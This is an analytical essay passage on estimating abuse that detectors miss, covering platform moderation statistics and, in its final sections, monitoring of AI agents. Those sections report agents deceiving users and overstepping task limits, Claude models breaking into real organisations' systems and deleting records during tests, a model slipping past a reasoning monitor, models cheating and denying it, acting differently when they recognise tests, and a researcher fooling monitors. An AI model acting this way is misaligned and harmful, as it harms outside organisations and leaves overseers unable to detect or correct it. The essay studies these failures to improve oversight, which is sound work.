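If enforcement detects 95% of easy items and 20% of hard ones, it reduces harm even if everyone switches to hard items, provided that a hard item is less than 1.25 times as harmful as an easy one. If only half switch, the limit is about 2.4 times. Enforcement could still do more harm than good if it led senders of junk links to become patient scammers who take people's savings, though no such change is documented in any of the cases.

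A feature such as coded spelling can be easy to detect but still be an unreliable sign of abuse, so enforcement based on it can produce false positives.

The argument that enforcement makes evasion harder is strongest when adversaries need something scarce, such as a bank account, and weakest when they only have to change a word. Language models have weakened the argument further for text.

Even where the defence holds, it doesn't justify spending ever more on the same cases. On the platform with 800 easy items and 200 hard ones, raising detection of the easy form from 95% to 99% would catch 32 more items, while raising detection of the hard form from 20% to 30% would catch 20 more. After 600 items have switched from the easy form to the hard one, the same improvements would catch 8 more easy items and 80 more hard ones.

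The platform should keep its detector for the easily detected form. It may catch very little once adversaries have adapted, but if the platform turned it off, they could go back to the easier method.

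## Estimating the abuse that was never caught

To decide whether to spend more on easy-to-detect or hard-to-detect abuse, a platform needs to know roughly how much of each it misses. It can't learn this from its enforcement records, which contain only what it caught. Facebook's figures for hate speech show how much those records can leave out.

### Two figures for hate speech on Facebook

In 2021, Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech, the share of removed content that it found before any user reported it, was over 97%. That year Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked tens of thousands of pages of internal research. One leaked study, quoted in CBS News' *Whistleblower*, estimated that Facebook "may action as little as 3-5% of hate" and about 0.6% of violence and incitement.

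Both figures can be right. Suppose people write 1,000 hateful posts and the company removes 40 of them, 39 of which its software found first. The proactive rate is 97.5%, but recall is only 4%.

The proactive rate can rise when enforcement gets worse. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which carries the opening of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that in about 2019 Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. This made the software look more successful than it was. Suppose software finds 90 posts and complaints lead to the removal of 10 more, so the proactive rate is 90%. If reviewers handle fewer complaints and remove only 3 of those 10, the rate rises to 97%, although the company removes seven fewer hateful posts.

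The leaked estimates are also hard to interpret, because they measured views. In mid-2019 a senior engineer estimated that automated systems removed posts that had generated 2% of the views of rule-breaking hate speech. In March 2021 another team put the figure at 3% to 5%. If the employees counted only views that had happened, a post that the software deleted before anyone saw it added nothing to the total. The estimates would then understate how much the software prevented. But the engineer also wrote that Facebook might never have a model that "captures even a majority of integrity harms", so he thought the software missed most of them.

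Rosen, replying for the company, argued that removals were the wrong measure, because Facebook also showed doubtful posts to fewer people and stopped recommending groups and pages that often posted them. He did not offer a different estimate of the share removed, and preferred to measure prevalence, which had fallen by almost half in three quarters to 0.05% of views. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021* (2021) gave 0.03% for the following quarter.

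### What prevalence leaves out

Prevalence is a better measure of what users experience, but it doesn't measure recall either. Facebook lists four reasons people may see a harmful post: the company finds it only after people have seen it, takes time to review it, reviews it and wrongly leaves it up, or never finds it. Prevalence combines all four, so it can't show how much abuse went undetected.

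A low prevalence also partly reflects how much other content people view. If people viewed twice as much of everything else and the same amount of hate speech, the prevalence of hate speech would fall by nearly half. Hate speech could account for 5 views in 10,000 whether the company catches 4% of it or 90%.

This difference between prevalence and recall is central to a recent dispute over Meta's cutback in automated removals in early 2025. The Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* points out that removals of hate speech on Facebook fell by 79% while prevalence barely changed. It says that this "should not be possible" unless users would never have seen the removed posts or the metric is faulty.

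In fact it is possible if removals had never prevented much. Suppose removals prevent a share c of the views that hate speech would otherwise get. If the company cuts removals by 79%, and with them the views they prevent, prevalence is multiplied by:

(1 − 0.21c) / (1 − c)

If c was 60%, prevalence should have more than doubled. If c was 4%, it should have risen by only about 3%, too little to show in Meta's rounded figure. Stable prevalence is therefore what we would expect from the leaked estimates, and it suggests that the earlier removals did little to reduce prevalence.

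Meta had also narrowed its definition of hate speech to allow some posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. A narrower rule reduces both removals and measured prevalence even if people post the same things as before. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) makes a similar point about removal counts, which reflect changes in abuse, enforcement and policy.

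The Institute's argument that small percentages can hide large numbers is stronger. It estimates that every 100,000 Australian Facebook users see hate speech about 577,000 times a year, or nearly six times each. (Its worldwide total of 5.8 billion views seems too low, since six views each for 3 billion users would be about 18 billion.) It also notes that the metric counts only the hate speech that Meta recognises.

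The findings of outside studies sometimes differ from Meta's figures. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* covers a report critical of Meta, which replied that its own data showed stable prevalence throughout 2025. Abuse can rise sharply in one part of a platform while the average over all views barely changes, so such figures conflict only if they cover the same material.

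#### The latest figures

Meta reports that prevalence was steady in most areas in the first half of 2026. Adult nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes this drop to using large language models to close gaps in enforcement. Violent content on Instagram rose from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15%.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, says the company was starting to use AI to measure prevalence at the same time, and that its next reports would reflect this. Some of the measured fall in nudity could therefore come from different labelling.

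Changes in how reviewers label content have affected measured prevalence before. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024), better reviewer training raised the measured prevalence of violent content on Facebook. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta again attributed the apparent rise to changes in reviewers' training and working methods. If the true prevalence was constant and the new labels were correct, the earlier reviewers had recognised only about two thirds of the nudity that the later reviewers did.

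Removal counts for fake accounts also need to be read alongside prevalence. Meta acted against 692 million fake accounts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth (Meta, 2026). Over the same period, it estimated that the share of daily active people who were fake rose from about 4% to 5%, so more fake accounts seem to have remained even though the company removed far more.

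### Twitter's "fewer than 5%"

Twitter's estimate of its fake accounts became the subject of a lawsuit in 2022, when Elon Musk tried to abandon his $44 billion purchase of the company. Twitter had told investors that fewer than 5% of its "monetizable daily active users" were false or spam accounts. Twitter counts as daily active users the accounts that log in on a given day, excluding those it has already identified as spam.

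In a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Twitter (2022) said that people reviewed 100 randomly chosen accounts from this group each day, or about 9,000 a quarter. Several trained reviewers judged each account independently, and they could see both its public activity and private information, such as how it had been registered.

The precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the population. Musk's lawyers argued that Twitter's daily sample was far too small because 100 accounts were less than 0.00005% of daily users. In its court filing, Twitter (2022) correctly called this an elementary statistical error. Twitter reported quarterly averages, and if reviewers label 5% of a quarter's 9,000 accounts as fake, the 95% margin of error is about half a percentage point either way. The margin for a single day's 100 accounts would be about four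 points.

Musk's side estimated that a third of visible accounts might be fake, and from this calculated that at least 10% of daily users were. It used Botometer, the bot detector whose scores Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had found unreliable. Twitter objected that Musk was measuring a different set of accounts, and that the tool had labelled Musk's own account a likely bot. Researchers quoted in SLPI's *Doubts cast over Elon Musk’s Twitter bot claims* added that the share of bots calculated this way depends on the score chosen as the cutoff for counting an account as a bot.

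The estimated share of fake accounts can depend heavily on which accounts are counted. Silicon Republic (2022) reported that the software company SparkToro examined 44,058 public Twitter accounts that had tweeted in the previous 90 days and judged 19.42% to be spam or fake. Many people log in to Twitter only to read, and including their accounts could lower that share. Suppose 1,000 accounts log in. If 200 of them tweet, and 39 of those are fake, along with 10 of the 800 that only read, then the fake share is 19.5% among accounts that tweet and 4.9% among all accounts that log in.

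In September 2022 Twitter's lawyer told the court that two data scientists working for Musk had estimated the share of fake accounts at 5.3% and 11%, according to Reuters' *Twitter lawyer tells court Musk has not backed up claims of fake accounts* (2022). Musk completed the purchase in October, before the case came to trial, so no court decided who was right.

The reviewers' recall was a bigger uncertainty than the sample size, which got most of the attention. A measured 5% meant a true rate of 5% if they recognised every fake account, but 10%, as Musk claimed, if they recognised half. Having several reviewers corrects one person's careless mistake, but doesn't help with a fake that would convince all of them. Twitter's reviewers had private data and were probably much better than the crowd workers who missed most of the social spambots. Twitter did not give a recall figure in its letter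 or the opening of its court response, and producing one would have been difficult because it required knowing which accounts were really fake.

### Random audits

A company can estimate what its detector misses by having people review a random sample of the items the detector did not flag. Because the sample is random, items from an adversary who has learned to get past the detector are as likely to be in it as any other unflagged items.

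Abuse among unflagged items is often so rare that reviewers find none, but that doesn't mean there is none. Suppose a platform has a million unflagged items and reviewers find no abuse in 3,000 of them. If a share p of the million is abusive, and the reviewers recognise all abuse, the chance of finding nothing is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

If 0.1% of a million items were abusive, a random audit of 3,000 of them would have about a 5% chance of finding no abuse. That chance would be even lower if the share were higher, so an audit that finds none puts the 95% upper bound at about 0.1%, or 1,000 abusive items in the million. For other sample sizes, the bound after finding no abuse is roughly 3 divided by the number of items reviewed.

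If the reviewers recognise only half of the abuse they look at, the same clean audit allows for twice as much, or 2,000 items. In general, for N unflagged items, n reviewed items and reviewers with recall r, the upper bound on the number of abusive items is about:

3N / (nr)

If r is 10%, the bound is 10,000. If the reviewers can't recognise the abuse at all, the audit provides no bound.

Even with perfect reviewers, an audit that finds no abuse can leave much uncertainty about how much was missed. A platform that removed 800 items and passed this audit could have missed up to 1,000 more, so its recall might be as low as 44%. In the earlier example of 1,000 abusive items, adaptation raised the number missed from 200 to 650. An audit of 3,000 out of a million unflagged items would find none of them 55% of the time before the change and 14% of the time after it. The platform would have to review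 30,000 unflagged items to lower the bound from 1,000 missed items to 100.

An audit that finds abuse gives an estimate with a range. Six abusive items in a sample of 3,000 would imply about 2,000 in the million, with a 95% interval from roughly 700 to 4,400.

#### Making rare abuse easier to find

Pinterest's daily sample favours suspicious items, so each review is more likely to find something. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, the chance of selecting an item is proportional to:

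views × (risk score + a small constant)

The risk score comes from Pinterest's enforcement models. Items with higher scores are more likely to be selected, and the estimate corrects for this by giving them less weight. The small constant gives even items with very low scores some chance of selection.

Using scores to choose the sample raised the share of violations in it by 6 to 11 times in three policy areas. In a simulation, it narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Relying much more heavily on the scores, by raising them to the fourth power, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as in the normal version, because the estimate then depended on a few heavily weighted items.

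Adversaries who have learned to get low scores from the enforcement models will also rarely appear in the sample. Suppose 1,000 well-disguised items each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection on a given day. On about 90% of days the sample contains none of them, so the estimate leaves this abuse out entirely. The confidence interval does not reflect the omission because it is calculated only from the items in the sample. When the sample does contain one of them, that item counts as 10,000, which makes the average over many days correct.

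Pinterest treats a sudden rise in estimated abuse as suspect until experts have checked the items that caused it. This is sensible because labelling errors can cause one. But the discovery of a well-hidden campaign could look the same at first, so the experts have to be able to recognise such a campaign.

Relying only on user reports would take less work, but Pinterest found that prevalence was only weakly correlated with confirmed reports. Many people don't report the abusive content they see, and some seek it out.

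An audit also has to examine the harmful behaviour itself. A random sample of SlopAds apps installed directly from the store would have looked clean even to a skilled reviewer.

### Correcting for imperfect reviewers

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake and label legitimate items as abusive. If their recall is r and their false positive rate is f, and the true share of abuse is θ, the share they label as abusive will be:

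m = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Rearranging this gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (m − f) / (r − f)

(The estimate of how much spam AI writes used the same formula, with a detector in place of the reviewers.)

Suppose reviewers label 0.10% of a random sample as abusive, their recall is 50% and their false positive rate is 0.05%. The corrected share is also 0.10%, because the missed abuse and the false positives happen to cancel. With no false positives it would be 0.20%, and with a false positive rate of 0.10% it would be zero.

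When abuse is rare, estimating its share depends on knowing a tiny false positive rate very precisely. Suppose the company gives the reviewers 10,000 items it knows to be legitimate, and they wrongly flag five. The estimated false positive rate is 0.05%, but because of chance, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.12%. The corrected share of abuse could then be anywhere from zero to 0.17%, and uncertainty about recall and the sample itself would widen that range.

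Pinterest concentrates on false positives for this reason. If 0.1% of views really go to violating content and the labeller has a false positive rate of 0.1%, about half of the violations it flags are mistakes. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected prevalence figure internally, but corrects it when the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

The correction can also produce impossible answers. The crowd workers who judged Twitter accounts caught 24% of social spambots and wrongly flagged 8% of genuine accounts. If reviewers with those error rates labelled 5% of a sample as fake, the formula would give a share of −19%. A negative share means that the error rates don't apply to that sample, or that the true share is near zero and the reviewers happened to flag fewer genuine accounts than expected.

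#### Where does the reviewers' recall come from?

Companies usually measure reviewers' recall on items whose correct labels they think they know. Pinterest checks its AI labeller against the majority vote of three people and against examples labelled by its policy experts. If a violation fools both the human labellers and the AI, it counts as legitimate and the AI's label is scored as correct.

One improvement is to investigate part of the sample more thoroughly. Suppose reviewers quickly check 3,000 random items and find 30 abusive ones. Investigators then spend hours on each of 300 items chosen at random from the 2,970 that passed, and find 3 more. That implies about 30 misses among all the items that passed, so the quick review caught about half of the abusive items. Because the investigators found only three, the uncertainty is wide, and the true share could be anywhere from roughly a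 quarter to over four fifths.

This is still better than testing reviewers on old examples, because the items come from abuse that people are producing now. The correction becomes biased if adversaries adapt and the company keeps using an old value of r. If reviewers once recognised 80% of abuse and now recognise 40%, a correction that still uses 80% will give an estimate that is half the true amount.

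### Seeded tests

A seeded test can also give an estimate of the residual. If the detector catches a share r of the known examples and has caught C real items, the estimated number missed is:

C(1 − r) / r

If a detector has caught 800 items and catches 160 of 200 test examples, its estimated recall is 80%. That implies 1,000 items in total, of which it missed 200.

The test is easy to run, and a failure can be very informative. The declared bots that Adalytics studied were a seeded test, and a detector that misses declared bots clearly has a problem. A pass is less reassuring, because adaptation makes the estimated number of missed items fall while the true number rises. In the earlier 1,000-item example, the detector caught only 350 items after adversaries had adapted, but still caught 80% of the old examples. The formula would then give about 88 missed items, when the true number was 650.

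Adding new examples reduces this bias, but the test also needs the right mix of easy and hard items. If the detector catches 95% of easy items and 20% of hard ones, a test with equal numbers of each gives a recall of 57.5%. That is the true recall only if half of the real abuse is hard to detect, and the operator doesn't know the actual share because most hard items go uncaught.

Buying examples from people who sell abuse is one way to keep a test current. DeKoven and colleagues did something similar when they signed up honeypot accounts with engagement services. Purchases show what ordinary customers currently get, including methods the platform's staff would not have thought of. But sellers may screen out suspicious buyers, as the online pharmacies did when they asked for identity documents, and some adversaries don't sell to the public at all.

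The people who run the detector shouldn't know which examples are in the test. Otherwise they may improve the detector only on those examples.

### Capture–recapture with two detectors

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method can be used to estimate the total amount of abuse, with two detectors in place of the two catches.

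Suppose one detector catches 300 abusive items and another catches 200, with 150 items caught by both. The second detector caught half of the first detector's 300 items. If it also catches half of all abuse, its 200 items imply a total of 400. In general, if the detectors catch n₁ and n₂ items and share m of them, the estimated total is:

N = n₁n₂ / m

Together the detectors caught 300 + 200 − 150 = 350 different items, so the estimate is that they missed 50.

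The estimate assumes that the two detectors are independent, meaning that an item that gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the second. Suppose there are another 500 items that neither detector can find. The two catches and their overlap stay the same, so the formula still gives 400. But the true total is now 900, so the detectors missed 550 items instead of 50, and their combined recall is 39% instead of 87.5%.

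The estimate can also be far too low even when every item has some chance of being caught. Suppose 200 items are easy to detect, and each detector has a 90% chance of catching each of them. Another 800 are hard to detect, and each detector has a 15% chance. Even if the detectors err independently on every item, each will catch about 300 and they will share about 180. The formula gives a total of 500, half of the true number. Easy items make up most of the overlap, so the formula overestimates the share of all items that each detector catches.

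Two detectors that specialise in different things produce the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If one looks for copied text and flags 300 items, and the other looks for hijacked computers and flags 200, they may have only 30 items in common, and the formula would give a total of 2,000. The estimate could also be too high if the first detector deletes what it catches before the second can examine it, because the overlap will be artificially small. The operator therefore has to record what each detector would have flagged on the same items.

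Adaptation usually lowers the estimate. An adversary who makes a message look more like ordinary conversation will probably get past both detectors. Suppose half the visible items in the original example become invisible to both detectors, so they catch 150 and 100 items, with 75 caught by both. The estimated total falls from 400 to 200, although nobody has stopped producing abuse.

It helps to use detectors that rely on very different evidence, such as the text of a message and the payment that follows it. Two classifiers trained on the same labelled examples are likely to miss the same abuse. A third detector can reveal some kinds of dependence between the other two, but not the items that all three miss.

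### Re-scanning old records

Detectors improve, so a company can keep a random sample of old material, including what it didn't flag, and run a newer detector on it later. Once people confirm the new finds, the company knows its old detector missed at least that many.

Suppose the old detector caught 800 items in January, and a later scan of everything else from that month finds 150 more. The old detector's recall in January was then at most 800/950, or 84%. If the company scanned only a tenth of the unflagged items and found 15, it would multiply that by ten and get the same estimate, with a margin of error.

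The SpamAssassin study was in effect a very large re-scan. The 2009 release exposed a group of messages that made up 12% of the archive. The 2007 release had flagged almost none of them.

Re-scanning past activity with improved detectors can reveal adaptation after the fact, which a test on old examples can't. But the newest months always look better than they should, because fewer of those detectors have been run on them. If January's total includes abuse found over the following year and November's includes only one month of later detections, abuse may seem to have fallen even if it was constant. The company should compare months at the same age, for example by counting only the abuse it found within 90 days of when it happened.

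Newer detectors also learn mainly from abuse that somebody eventually noticed. If a technique worked for six months and its users moved on before anyone discovered it, and nobody discovered it afterward, no later detector will have learned to look for it. A re-scan therefore gives a lower bound on the amount of abuse missed, and the undercount is likely to be largest for the most successful adversaries.

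The records may no longer exist, either. In March 2022 Twitter discovered that it had been overcounting its daily users for three years. It could correct the figures only back to late 2020 because, under its data retention policies, it no longer had the earlier data. Pinterest stores the sampled items with their labels and sampling weights, so it can label them again when its policies or models change. This takes much less storage than keeping everything, though platforms may have to delete even a sample for privacy reasons.

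### What can be bounded

A lower bound on missed abuse is fairly easy to get. Any item that reviewers confirm is abusive but the detector did not flag is a miss, whatever we assume about other adversaries.

A random audit can also put an upper bound on how much unflagged abuse reviewers would recognise, and the bound tightens as the company pays for more reviews. The other methods can't give such a bound, because a seeded test depends on its examples, capture–recapture depends on the detectors being independent, and a re-scan depends on what the newer detector has learned.

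There is no upper bound on the total amount of missed abuse without an assumption about reviewers' recall, the share of abuse they would recognise. Reviewing ten times as many items doesn't help, because the same reviewers would keep making the same mistakes. Estimates of the total should therefore cover a range of recall values instead of giving a single number. For the clean audit of 3,000 items, the estimate is up to 1,000 if reviewers recognise everything, up to 2,000 if they recognise half, and up to 10,000 if they recognise a tenth.

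Adaptation can distort trends as well as levels, so that measured abuse falls while true abuse rises. Comparing two months cancels out a blind spot only if the blind spot stays constant, and adaptation can make it grow. If true abuse rises from 1,000 items to 1,200 while the share that reviewers can recognise falls from 80% to 60%, the measured amount falls from 800 to 720.

Some abuse that no reviewer would recognise still leaves evidence elsewhere. A patient scammer's messages may look like friendship, but the victim eventually notices the money has gone. A platform could take a random sample of fraud victims, as crime surveys do with households, trace the conversations that led to their losses and check how many its detectors had flagged. This would measure recall for frauds that victims notice and are willing to talk about. It wouldn't work for the automated accounts that retweeted a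 candidate in Rome, because people who saw the retweets had no way of knowing they had been deceived.

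## What the record implies for monitoring AI agents

Companies that run AI models have to look for two kinds of abuse. People may misuse a model, for example to break into computer systems, and an agent may misbehave while doing a legitimate task. Enforcement could change what monitors see in three ways:

- People who misuse models may change tactics or move to models that nobody monitors, much as spammers and ad-fraud operators did.
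- Developers may train a model not to do what they detect, or release whichever model does it least. Misbehaviour they don't detect would remain, as careful spambots did on Twitter. But Twitter could only remove a spambot, whereas training changes the model itself, and no earlier case has a counterpart to that.
- A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The closest counterpart is the SlopAds apps, which looked harmless to most examiners, although their operators had designed them to do so.

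### Attackers who use open models

The best recent account of misuse is a blog post by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which Martin (2026) summarises in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents. The attackers combined ready-made hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

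Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computer, where the developer can't monitor it. Illegal resellers sell access to a company's model without permission.

The NCSC's account doesn't show that attackers turned to an open model after losing access to a monitored one, though attackers in that position might well do so. Investigators would need to know that the same attackers had used a monitored model before they could establish displacement. Some may have picked an open model because it was cheap, and others may be newcomers who never tried anything else.

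Resold access fits displacement less well. Somebody who buys it to avoid a ban has adapted, but the model presumably still runs on its developer's computers, so the abuse has not left the monitored model. The developer may see the requests without knowing who sent them, and banning the reseller's account may stop the attacker only until the reseller opens another. Resellers may also attract people who just want a lower price.

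The NCSC added that the attacks were noisy and so easy to detect, though Martin notes that this may change if future hacking software is designed for stealth. The reported rise is therefore a rise in attacks that defenders noticed. If organisations only get better at spotting noisy attacks, they give attackers a reason to become quieter. Fixing the underlying weaknesses is better because it makes both noisy and quiet attacks less valuable. According to the NCSC, good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

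Developers' records cover misuse of their own models. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They span seven areas of harm, including fraud, surveillance and hacking. But records like these don't show what a banned user does after switching to a downloaded open model.

Investigators could test for displacement directly by starting from the victims. They could sample AI-assisted intrusions, identify the model used in each, and ask developers whether they had recently banned the people responsible.

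### What agents have done so far

Much of the public evidence on agents' own misbehaviour comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and information about how they monitored them, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. METR looked at whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that they plausibly could have started a small one, but not a highly robust one.

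METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

The list is not a representative sample of what agents do. METR took 18 of the incidents from its own tests, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. Another 21 come from Anthropic's published reports on its models, 3 from an OpenAI blog post, and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. A company that investigates its models thoroughly and publishes its findings will look worse on such a list than one that does neither.

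METR observes that none of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. This is reassuring only about these 44 cases, because an agent that had erased the evidence well would probably not appear on the list. METR also acknowledges that companies may have missed much more severe incidents or kept them private.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June reports that, on hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

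Asking AI models whether they cheated is not a dependable way to find out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

### Four intrusions that monitors missed

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident. In all four, the instructions described a simulated hacking exercise with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

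In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside computers installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, and deleted records there. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

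Anthropic found the first three incidents by reviewing about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. PyPI, by contrast, had removed the malicious package within an hour. The fourth incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Its first search had left out some transcripts of tests that also had internet access, and staff came across them while gathering material for METR.

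Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected the 9.2 million (about 2%) with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The search was well suited to this kind of incident, because a model that breaks into an outside system has to contact it, just as SlopAds had to send bid requests. It provides much less evidence about misbehaviour that stays inside the company's own systems. The search did find the four known incidents again, but that is a very small seeded test. Even if the four were typical, a search with a recall of only 47% would find all of them 5% of the time.

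Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth:

| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions as they happen | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Classifiers that block dangerous autonomous actions | Would have blocked two of three |
| New monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards | Would have missed Mythos 5 but caught the others |

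Anthropic had run the original tests without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard when testing how well a model can hack. The results in the table are encouraging, but they come from known incidents, and some of the monitors are new.

Mythos 5 got past the monitor that read its reasoning because the model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of the four incidents. A monitor can therefore fail even when the agent isn't trying to evade it, if the monitor accepts the agent's mistaken account of what is happening.

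### Removing what the monitor sees

Penalising behaviour that a monitor detects can train a model to hide the behaviour or to stop it, and the monitor's count alone can't show which has happened.

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10 of every 1,000 tasks, and the monitor catches 8. The developer then trains the model until the monitor catches only 0.8 per 1,000 tasks. The table compares two possible results. In one, the 7.2 cases the monitor no longer catches have all stopped. In the other, half of them still happen undetected.

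| Per 1,000 tasks | Before training | Misbehaviour stopped | Half of it hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by the monitor | 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Missed | 2 | 2 | 5.6 |
| Total | 10 | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| Monitor's recall | 80% | 29% | 12.5% |

The monitor reports a 90% fall in both cases, while the true fall is 72% or 36%. Recall drops sharply even when the model hides nothing, because training removes the cases the monitor was good at catching. Bans produce the same selection effect among spammers.

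Choosing the model with the best test result can also make it look safer than it is. Suppose a developer has ten candidate models that all misbehave in 2% of tasks, and tests each on 200 tasks. The models will average four incidents each, but there is about a 61% chance that at least one of them will have one incident or none. If the developer releases that model and quotes its test result, its incident rate will appear to be at most a quarter of the average, though it is no different from the others. Retesting the chosen model on new tasks would correct this.

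The evidence on whether Anthropic's later models really improved is mixed but fairly encouraging. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models also did best on a separate test of biased reasoning, the tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. Anthropic had kept that test out of training, so the models could not have learned to pass that particular test. Adding more training environments aimed at good behaviour also reduced biased reasoning on the test, which suggests that the training taught something more general.

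Still, Anthropic designed the test around a failure it already knew about. Before the incidents, it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, and it expects its testing has other gaps.

### When a model recognises a test

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a model recognises a share q of tests, misbehaves at a rate t in those and at a rate b in the rest, the measured rate is:

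m = (1 − q)b + qt

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the tests it doesn't recognise as tests and never in those it does. If it recognises half of them, the measured rate is 2.5%. If its successor recognises 80%, the rate falls to 1%, and the developer may report a 60% improvement although the new model behaves no better in real use.

When a model recognises a test, the measured rate of harmful actions can rise as well as fall, although people usually worry about the fall. In Anthropic's simulation, the two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. A model that considers an attack in a simulation harmless may attack more readily in a test than in ordinary work. The 30% figure could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of real behaviour, and Anthropic is cautious about applying it to the real world.

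Mistaking real systems for simulated ones may not fully explain why the models attacked them. Anthropic first gave roughly that explanation but later withdrew it as too strong. When it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly acknowledged such signs in about 1% of its actions.

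Mythos 5's answers also varied with their expected audience. Anthropic paused the recorded run at various points and asked the model whether its actions might cause real harm. The model acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time normally and 27% of the time when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read. Anthropic says the effect is not large, but it is direct evidence that an expected audience can change what a model reports.

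AISI deliberately allowed the same model internet access in its tests. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models were aware of the test.

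Repeating the same test won't settle that disagreement, since each explanation predicts a better score. Records of ordinary use would help more, because they contain no test for the model to recognise. If a model has really improved, it should also misbehave less often in ordinary use.

### Catch rates on staged misbehaviour

Real misbehaviour by agents is rare and hard to find, so researchers often stage it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February describes an experiment in which METR gave agents a second task alongside an ordinary one. Another model reviewed their actions and tried to work out which agents were pursuing a second task. How often this monitor succeeded depended on how capable it was relative to the agent.

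A catch rate from an experiment like this therefore applies only to the agent and monitor tested. If a developer upgrades its agent but keeps the old monitor, the earlier rate may overstate how often the monitor will catch the new agent, even if the new agent is no more likely to misbehave.

Staged examples may also be easier to spot than natural ones. METR's (2025) collection of transcripts includes 103 natural examples of agents trying to bypass or ignore the limits of a task, and 81 of other behaviour, such as giving up early. METR describes the behaviour in its 1,505 staged runs, which include direct sabotage, as more explicit. A monitor could catch nearly all of the staged runs and still miss an agent that gives up and reports success.

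The same collection shows roughly how much a search can miss. It includes 8,229 runs that METR presumed to be harmless because it had neither detected nor induced misbehaviour in them. Based on runs checked by hand, METR expected about 6% of these labels to be wrong, or about 490 runs, which is more than twice the number of natural examples listed. Many of the errors may be minor, but if they are all missed misbehaviour, the search found only about a quarter of the natural cases.

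Staged misbehavior can also test a monitor against a more capable opponent than today's agents. A METR researcher spent some weeks working inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. Current models plan hard tasks in written reasoning that monitors can read, so METR concluded that these models would find it very hard to fool the monitors.

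That conclusion depends on the reasoning staying honest and readable. It would fail if training taught models to omit incriminating plans, and a catch rate measured on older models would not reveal the change.

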